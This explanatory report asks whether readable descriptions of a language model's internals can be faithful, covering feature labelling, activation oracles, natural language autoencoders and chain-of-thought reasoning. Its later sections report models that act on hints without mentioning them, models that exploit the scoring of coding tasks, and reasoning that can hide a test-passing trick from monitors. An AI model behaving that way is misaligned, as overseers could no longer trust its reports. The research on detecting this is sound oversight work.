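# Whether readable reports of an AI model's internal computation can be faithful records or are always interpretations

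## What a faithful report of a computation would be

A large language model is a program that continues text. To produce words, it performs billions of arithmetic operations that no programmer wrote out and that people can't understand by looking at them. Researchers have developed methods for describing these internal workings in readable sentences. Some rely on the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before an answer. Others start from the numbers inside the model and produce an English description of them. Developers already use such descriptions in safety work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they helped in the audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. People disagree about whether either kind of text can be a faithful record of what the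 model computed or is always somebody's interpretation.

### Tokens, layers and activations

In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Dallas prompt has about ten. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and another called the multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position separately. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every position. This list is called an activation, and it is the model's internal state at that layer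 and position. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's activation at the last position, which is the word "is".

Taken together, the activations leave nothing out. They are the intermediate results of the computation, and anyone who had all of them, along with the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from prompt to prompt), could repeat every step. Even one activation holds a surprising amount. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to two different activations at the last position. Their argument considers the squared distance between the activations for prompts s and s′ as a function of the weights θ:

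h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one, and ordinary training does not cause one. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. The theorem has exceptions, including quantization (rounding the numbers to save memory) and deliberately rigged weights.

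Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice. Their algorithm works from left to right. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. It needs the activations of all positions at one layer. Recovery from the final activation alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the problem for GPT-2, an early language model, as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

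A person still can't read an activation directly. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so ten tokens produce 92,160 numbers, and current models are far larger. The bigger problem is that no single number stands for a concept such as Texas. As Anthropic explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), each concept involves many of the model's neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

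### Report, record and interpretation

From here on, a report is any human-readable text that someone offers as an account of what a model computed. Examples include the model's own explanation of its answer, a researcher's caption on a diagram of the model's internals, and the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of models in which one writes a text from an activation and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

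A report is a record if the event it documents determines its content and someone can check it against that event. A log entry stating that the ninth token was "Dallas" meets both conditions. A saved file of activations would too, but people cannot read it. The difficulty is to produce a report of the computation that people can read and that still meets both conditions.

An interpretation is a report whose content depends partly on choices, vocabulary or inferences that its writer supplied. In their work on the Dallas prompt, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found features (recurring patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a concept), looked at the texts in which these features were active, sorted related ones by hand into a group, and named the group "Texas". The researchers supplied the grouping and the name for activity that was in the model, and they describe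 their diagrams as simplified and in part subjective. An interpretation like this can still be true, because the term only describes where some of a report's content came from.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging reports come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. Researchers had often failed to distinguish the two, but an explanation can have either property without the other.

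A model's explanation of its own computation can be plausible without being faithful. After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Their trace of the computation instead shows one pathway estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out only the last digit, from a stored association that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The two pathways combined to give 95, and no step in the trace resembles carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, because the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text but learned to add by a separate route. Their trace is itself a report, and it rests on a substitute model that only approximates the original.

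An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give the extreme example of a copy of all the model's weights, which would be a perfectly faithful "explanation" but would convince nobody because nobody could follow it. They also warn that in less extreme cases, when an explanation looks odd, either the explanation is wrong or the model works in an odd way, and the oddness alone does not show which. For example, the two-pathway account of 36 + 59 looks stranger than the schoolbook one, but that alone does not make it wrong.

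Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment. People who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Testing whether people work better with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They see the real danger in cases such as a judge relying on a risk prediction about a defendant because the explanation sounds right.

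Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An interpretation only approximates a reasoning process, so it loses information, and any method will produce interpretations that diverge from the process on some inputs. Every method would therefore fail a pass-or-fail test, and such a test can't help in choosing between them. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, even a single input.

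Their argument covers methods applied across many inputs, and it is weaker against a single sentence. "The prompt mentions a city" is true of the Dallas computation, even though it leaves out nearly everything about it. Omission and error are different faults, and judging a report claim by claim distinguishes them. A report is faithful to the degree that its claims are true of the computation that took place.

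### Three things a claim can be about

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes three kinds of truth about a computation: those about the input, those the internal state determines, and those about the whole process that led from input to output. The Dallas prompt provides an example of each.

| The claim is about | Example | What a check requires |
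|---|---|---|
| the input | "The prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas." | the prompt |
| one internal state | "The activation at the last position represents Texas." | access to the activation and a way to decode it |
| the process | "The model reached 'Austin' by way of Texas and did not simply recall a memorised sentence." | experiments on the model, such as changing the state and watching the output |

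A reader can check only the first sentence unaided. The claims that matter most for oversight, about what a model plans or intends, belong in the last row. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the same limit for their NLAs. They can verify that a description misstates the input, but the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable.

Denamganaï also gives the distinction a formal shape. Let π be one run of the model, with its weights, its input and all its steps, and let A_proc(π) be the set of accounts true of that run. The accounts that the input alone settles form a subset of these. An activation h settles an account only if the account holds for every run that could have produced h:

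A_h(h) = ⋂ { A_proc(π′) : π′ produces h }

Denamganaï assumes that an activation may leave out details of its input. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, by which the final activation almost surely determines the prompt, given known weights and exact arithmetic. The prompt and the weights together determine the entire run, so in principle a single activation would settle everything, including the process. But a detail that is recoverable in principle may be in a form that no practical decoder can extract, or the model may never use it. Finding "Texas" in an activation therefore doesn't show that the model used it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words even though neither was relevant to the task.

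Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, build that last point into their definition. They call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. The table's second sentence doesn't meet this standard, because it describes what the state contains but not what the state does. This report uses the term more broadly, so a claim of any of the three kinds can be faithful, provided it is clear which kind it is.

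### How to tell

Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness. Most of them come down to five criteria:

- Accuracy: each claim is true of the input, state or process that it concerns.
- Completeness: the report covers all the factors that mattered for the output.
- Dependence on the state: a relevant change in the activation, or a scrambling of the model's weights, changes the report.
- Prediction under intervention: when someone alters the state, the output changes as the report implies.
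- Agreement with independent methods: a technique that works in a different way supports the same claim.

An account can be true without being informative. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, and Denamganaï points out that if a contest rewards any true account, a contestant can win with such a sentence. He therefore measures how informative an account is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" scores zero, while an account true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9, using natural logarithms.

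The intervention test is harder to pass and harder to carry out cleanly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if its importance scores predict the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if those interventions are limited to kinds of disturbance that training has prepared the model for. Lyu and colleagues explain why this restriction matters. If a researcher deletes a word and the model's confidence drops, the word may have been important, or the altered sentence may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

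Researchers do not agree on how to weigh the criteria, or even on what some tests assume. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, using the example of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by entirely different steps. If they are right, a report can match every output of a model and still describe the wrong process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates eight existing measures in a common formal scheme. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

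People hold three positions on whether such reports can be faithful. The first is that a report can be a faithful record if the method that produces it ties the text closely enough to the model's internal state. The second is that every report is an interpretation, because describing numbers in words requires choosing which words to use and what to include, and the numbers don't determine those choices. The third is that a report is a source, like a letter or chronicle that a historian uses, and readers should believe each claim only to the extent that it holds up when tested.

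## How text is produced from a model's activations

Which of these positions suits a particular report depends partly on how the report was produced. In every method for turning activations into text, the numbers inside the model determine the result of some steps. In other steps, a researcher makes a choice, such as which texts to use, or a second language model supplies the wording. There are three families of methods. One attaches short labels to parts of the model, and another trains a language model to answer questions about an activation. The third and most recent is the NLA.

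### Labels for neurons and features

A neuron is a single unit inside the model that produces one number at each token, and researchers call it active when that number is high. To find out what a neuron responds to, they run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. People used to do this by hand, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

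*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the first step, in which an "explainer" model receives a sequence of tokens with a neuron's activation at each one and writes a short phrase for what the neuron responds to. In the second step, GPT-4 gets the phrase and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The third step compares the predictions with the real activations, and a closer match gives the phrase a higher score.

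Suppose the neuron has high values on "Lyon", "Paris" and "Marseille" in the collected passages, and GPT-4 labels it "French cities". Given that label and the sentence "We flew from Lyon to Rome", GPT-4 would predict a high value on "Lyon" and low values elsewhere. If the neuron is also active on "Rome", the prediction is wrong and the score drops. "European cities" would have fitted the original passages equally well, so the label depends on which passages the researchers show GPT-4 as well as on the neuron.

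In a summary of the same title, OpenAI reported labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. OpenAI also noted that a label describes only the inputs a neuron responds to. A neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

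Since each neuron takes part in many concepts, later work mostly labels features instead. Researchers find these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction (a fixed list of numbers), and each a is the strength of that direction in this activation. Nearly all the a's are zero. Training produces the directions without names, so a language model names them afterwards, much as GPT-4 named neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline for doing this at scale. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

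A low score can mean that the label is bad, that the model making the predictions is weak, or that the feature has no simple meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticises the usual scoring for not separating these causes. People also have to choose many settings, such as the wording and structure of the prompt, the data that the labelling model sees, and how much thinking it may do. Lin and Chanin (2026) call these choices "vibes-based" in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability website Neuronpedia.

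A label of this kind describes a feature across many texts. A researcher who uses the label "French cities" to interpret a feature that is active in a new prompt assumes that the feature means the same thing there as it did in the passages the labelling model saw. The other two families avoid this assumption because they produce text from the particular activation being studied.

### Models that answer questions about an activation

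In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, an approach called LatentQA. In work that Anthropic published in December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained such models more broadly and called them activation oracles. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, the model whose activations it will read.

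A language model normally receives only tokens, so the researchers need a way to insert an activation. They put placeholder tokens into the oracle's prompt. *Activation Oracles*, an introductory blog post, gives the example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this positive sentiment?", in which the three question marks hold places for three activations from layer 18 of the target. Near the start of the oracle's own stack of layers, a program adds one activation to the oracle's internal state at each placeholder:

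h′ᵢ = hᵢ + (‖hᵢ‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) · vᵢ

In this formula, hᵢ is the oracle's state at placeholder i, vᵢ is the activation from the target, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The fraction rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ. If the oracle's state has length 5 and the activation has length 50, the program divides the activation by ten before adding it, so that it doesn't dominate the sum. The original LatentQA method replaced the state at the placeholder instead of adding to it.

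The oracle then has to learn to read what it receives, and for this it needs questions with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for activations. The researchers get round this by taking activations from texts about which they already know something, and they use three sources:

- Hidden instructions. The target receives an instruction, for example to act like a pirate, and the researchers collect activations from the conversation that follows. The oracle must answer questions about how the target tends to behave. Another model, which can see the instruction, writes the correct answers.
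- Classification datasets. The researchers turn seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The datasets supply the answers.
- Surrounding text. The oracle must predict the words just before or just after the token from which the activation came. The text itself is the answer, so this source can grow without anyone writing or labelling anything.

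Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one item of the first kind. The conversation is about logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics, the question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes and sparks curiosity. Someone who had read the conversation could have given that answer without access to the activation. The same is true of the other two sources, since every training answer comes from the text or instruction that led to the activation, not from examining the activation itself. When somebody asks an oracle what a model is planning, the oracle therefore has to generalize from training on different kinds of questions.

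Oracles can apply their training to new cases to some degree. In one test, researchers trained a target model to play Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without ever stating it. They took activations from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracle had trained only on activations taken before the target learned the game. Across four tests, each involving something researchers had trained into the target, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three. Performance also rose as the researchers added more training data and more kinds of it. *Building better activation oracles* later trained oracles on text the target had written and fed in activations from more layers, but these changes improved capability only marginally.

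A person decides what to ask an oracle, and the wording of the question can affect the answer. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that an oracle will not reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

### The parts of a natural language autoencoder

The NLA needs no question, and its main training stage needs no known correct answers. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version, which in an NLA is a piece of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if the activation rebuilt from it is close to the original.

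The system uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays unchanged and supplies the activations.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. Its fixed prompt gives it the role of a "meticulous AI researcher" and includes instructions to write four or five short snippets describing the content of a vector. One special token in the prompt marks where the vector belongs. A program replaces that token's numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant that the researchers choose. The verbalizer is sensitive to this constant. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. The verbalizer then writes its text token by token, sampling each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can describe the same activation differently on different runs.

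The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Its input is a prompt that presents the description as a summary of some text. A final learned step converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original. The reconstructor isn't given the original activation or the prompt that produced it, so it has only the verbalizer's words and what it can infer from them.

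The researchers also choose which layer to read activations from, which affects what appears in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through each target model for their main measurements.

### The reconstruction score

Both halves of the NLA train to reduce one quantity, the average squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

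L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here h is an activation, z is the text the verbalizer generates for it, and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that text. E stands for an average over many activations and over the texts the verbalizer might generate for each.

The number L means little by itself, because an error that is small for one set of activations may be large for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

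FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The symbol h̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the average squared distance of the activations from that mean. This is the error a reconstructor would make if it ignored the text and always output the mean. Such a reconstructor would have an FVE of 0. A perfect one would score 1, and one that did worse than the mean would score below 0.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, their squares are 0.04 each, and the squared error is 0.08. If 0.08 is also the average error over all activations, and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.40, then

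FVE = 1 − 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.8

If the activations had been more alike, with an average squared distance of 0.20 from their mean, the same error would have given an FVE of only 0.6.

Before computing the error, the researchers rescale every activation to length 1, as in the example, so FVE measures how well the text preserves an activation's direction but not its original length. FVE is calculated from the numbers in the activations and doesn't measure whether the text is accurate, so an FVE of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of the claims in the text are true.

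### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor starting from plain copies of the target model, but training was unstable. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as FVE rose. They solved this with a warm start, first training both models on summaries written by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5.

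The researchers take passages of text, cut each one off at a random point, run it through the target, and save the activation at the last token. About 95 per cent of the passages resemble the general text that language models are first trained on, and the rest come from conversations with earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 receives the same passage and writes a summary. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

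Claude is given the passage but never the activation. Its instructions are to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, rather than to write an ordinary summary. The list should focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops, and the last item must describe the very end of the passage. The suggested types of feature include grammatical constraints, genre, the direction of an argument and repeated patterns.

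One passage describes a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a title, "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the account of a cabinet meeting that should come next, and the need to complete "Jos" as "Joseon Dynasty". These are sensible inferences about what a language model would probably need at that point, but a different model given the same passage might have listed other features.

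Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and accept that it brings unknown biases into the text. They expected these biases to do less harm on general text than on conversations, where Claude might try to guess the thoughts of an AI assistant, but they did not study this carefully. After the warm start, the NLA typically has an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

### Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction error

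After the warm start, no one supplies the verbalizer with texts to imitate. It writes its own descriptions and receives a reward according to how well the reconstructor can use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat the following steps many times:

1. They draw a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes a group of different descriptions for each one.
2. The reconstructor converts every description into a guess, and a small adjustment to its weights moves its guesses closer to the real activations.
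3. Each description earns a reward that is higher when its reconstruction error is lower. A small adjustment to the verbalizer's weights makes high-scoring descriptions more likely.

For the open models, the third step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each description relative to the others for the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the last.

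In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, so halving an error of 0.08 raises the reward as much as halving an error of 0.40. They consider the logarithm optional. In informal runs without it, training was slower, but the text was better written at the same FVE.

They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the style of the warm start:

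reward = −log ‖h − R(z)‖² − β · D(V ‖ V₀)

V is the current verbalizer, and V₀ is the verbalizer as it was just after the warm start. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two give every next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. If the current verbalizer writes a word with probability 0.5 where the earlier one would have given it 0.05, that word adds ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, to the estimate of D. The researchers set β, which controls how much D counts against a better reconstruction. The penalty keeps the descriptions fluent and close in style to Claude's summaries. At the end of training, they still have the summaries' short paragraphs with bold topic headings.

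The text's length must also be limited. If the verbalizer could copy out the entire input, the reconstructor, which began as a copy of the target, could process the same words again and arrive at nearly the same activation. The score would be excellent, but the reader would learn nothing new from the text. The NLAs for Claude models write fewer than 500 tokens and train on activations from passages longer than that, so they can't copy the whole input, though their descriptions sometimes quote sentences from it word for word. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that when training also penalises length severely, the text shrinks to a few words that repeat the end of the input, and occasionally to nothing.

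Each tenfold increase in training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips.

A finished description still looks much like one of Claude's summaries. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 has read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and must complete the couplet. The NLA describes the activation at the line break in five short paragraphs. They identify a humorous children's verse and repeatedly mention a rabbit, although the prompt doesn't mention one. One paragraph also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which isn't in the prompt either.

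### What the training does and does not require

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. It also doesn't explicitly reward faithful text. They attribute the text's readability to the warm start and the penalty. The activation does constrain the text, because a description that carries no information about the activation can't help reconstruct it, but many different texts could carry that information.

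*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much of the warm start survives this process, using an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 150 tokens. In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations, about 12 per cent of the training. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave no information about any of them and took up space that more useful words could fill.

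The researchers then asked Claude to write deliberately false summaries. The resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with ordinary summaries, and nearly all of its claims remained false. Reinforcement learning had removed a remark that did not help the reconstructor, but it does little to remove false claims that help.

Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same design, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar system, called Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev worked with the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, another small open model. He also used a warm start, GRPO and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and he limited the text to 128 tokens. The main difference was that his warm start used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and of predicting nearby words, instead of summaries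 by Claude.

Chalnev's reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a squared error of 0.4, but converting it into an FVE requires knowing how spread out the activations were. When the reconstructor turned 1,000 descriptions back into activations, the closest match was the correct original in 95.7 per cent of cases.

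The descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description mentioned a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev warned that the round trip rewards any words that bring the reconstructor into a state similar to the original, whether or not the text is faithful. He had found no good training signal that would reward better descriptions.

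## Written reasoning and its summaries as reports

The methods described so far start from an activation, which someone or something else has to put into words. By contrast, the model itself writes its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives the length of this text as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Companies read it to look for misbehaviour, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring.

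### A step in the computation and an account of it

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Anthropic's *Thinking*, another developer guide, gives the example of a user asking Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning divides 1071 by 462, notes the remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147, and continues until it reaches 21. Once the model has written 147, it can use that number in the next division, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. The process has two stages:

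c ~ M(· | x), then ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

The model M first samples a chain of thought c from the question x, then samples the answer ŷ from x and c together.

This gives a chain of thought a better claim to be a record than an NLA description. The target model never uses the verbalizer's text, but deleting a line from a chain of thought can change the answer. A chain of thought can still be unfaithful, however, because the second stage of the formula includes the question x, and anything in x can influence the answer without passing through the reasoning. Attention also lets the model draw on its activations at earlier positions, which hold far more information than the tokens it wrote there. The model may have computed the answer before it started writing, in which case the reasoning only justifies it.

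An explanation written after the answer has a weaker claim to being a faithful record than reasoning written before it. In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) distinguish "explain-then-predict", which covers chains of thought, from "predict-then-explain", where the text serves only to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 belongs to the second kind. The model had already given 95 as its answer when it described carrying the 1, so the description can't have helped to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method. If the model had written the same words before answering, they would have been input for its later tokens, so the answer might really have depended on them and the description could have been true.

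Šekrst and Geld argue that readers mistake both chains of thought and NLA descriptions for reports on a process, when the text is something a model has learned to produce alongside that process. They see a parallel in psychology, where people's accounts of their own reasons can differ from what governed their behaviour.

### Testing the reasoning with hints

Researchers usually can't tell from a chain of thought what the model relied on, so they add an influence of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" in front of the question. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers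 check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They ignore cases where the model doesn't switch.

Turpin and colleagues reported early results of this kind in 2023. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that, in this line of work, a bias or hint strongly influenced the answer but was rarely mentioned in the reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, could also use a hint without mentioning it.

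*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to several families of reasoning models. The results varied considerably between families, but models in all of them acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The overall figure also depended on the method of classification. Claude Sonnet classified 69.7 per cent of the responses as faithful, while a second method, which combined keyword patterns with another language model, put the figure at 82.6 per cent. For sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A single percentage from a hint test therefore depends as much on the definition of "acknowledging a hint" as on the model.

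The same study found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers to users. It measured this gap by keyword matching alone, so the size is approximate.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider option C more seriously, and the model then finds a good argument for C. The written argument may truly describe how the model got from there to its answer, even though it omits why the model looked at C in the first place. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so a mention doesn't show that the hint mattered. Even so, a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered will get the wrong impression.

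### Damaging the reasoning and looking inside

Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part they changed. They found the effect varied widely between tasks. Unlike the hint test, this test measures whether the answer depends on the text. It can't show that the text gives the real reasons, since an answer can depend on a few intermediate results while the explanation around them is wrong.

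Bhan and colleagues point out that changing a model's input and watching its output does not examine the internal process. The answer may also change for a reason other than the one the researchers introduced. Some researchers have therefore compared explanations with the model's internals. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching, which replaces internal states to find which ones matter, and measured how far the same states mattered for both the answer and its explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, alignment-tuned ones tended to give more faithful explanations.

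Bhan and colleagues instead decode activations at chosen positions and layers into text or concepts, and check whether each result supports the model's explanation. In one of their examples, the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*. The explanation's score depends on how the checks are combined. If one decoded activation supports the explanation (a score of 1) and another doesn't (0), it scores 0 under their strictest rule, 1 under the most lenient and 0.5 if the scores are averaged.

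This checks one report against another, because the decoded text is also a report that can be wrong. Bhan and colleagues accept that their method can't capture the whole internal process and class it as a test of consistency. The test is still useful if the two reports come from sufficiently different methods. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends that anyone who uses a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reasons should test whether it is faithful and publish the result. It also describes attempts to improve faithfulness through training, for example by giving the important steps in the text more influence on the answer.

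### Tasks that require written reasoning

In 2025 Emmons and colleagues offered a more optimistic reading of the hint experiments. They argued that the failures came from tasks where the model didn't need a chain of thought. A model can accept a professor's suggestion in a single pass and then write a justification, but on a task too hard for a single pass, it has to write out intermediate steps, which a reader can follow.

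Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of what a model did. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the chain of thought, and the property might be whether the first model cheated on a coding task. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when the reasoning was necessary. They also cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, in which monitors reliably caught frontier models exploiting the scoring of coding tasks.

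Two studies from 2026 accept part of this argument but show that it doesn't go far enough. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the point mathematically. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when it reveals nothing. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for. Then

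I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is the information the reasoning provides about the output beyond what the prompt provides. If a task requires reasoning, this is above zero. The first term on the right is the information the reasoning provides about the property Y, and the second is the information it provides about the rest of the output. Suppose a model writes a sorting program, and the monitor wants to know whether the program includes a trick to pass a particular test. The reasoning might explain the sorting method in full and contain nothing about the trick, in which case the second term would be large and the first would be zero. So monitoring is possible when a task requires reasoning, but the monitor may still not find what it is looking for.

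Bürger and colleagues found this in experiments. Their running example is a model that diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as age. The model may need to write out how it converts the laboratory values into familiar units, but may then take the patient's age into account in a single pass without mentioning it. They replace the distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels.

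| Level | What requires written reasoning | Example from the diagnosis task | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can make the diagnosis without reasoning | Many failures in earlier studies |
| 1 | The answer | The model must convert units in writing, but can take age into account separately | Failures found by Bürger and colleagues |
| 2 | The use of the monitored property | Age slightly biases the reasoning that leads to the diagnosis | Failures found by Bürger and colleagues |
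| 3 | Several consecutive steps mainly about the property | The model has to reason about age at length | Nearly perfect monitoring by Emmons and colleagues, probably at this level |

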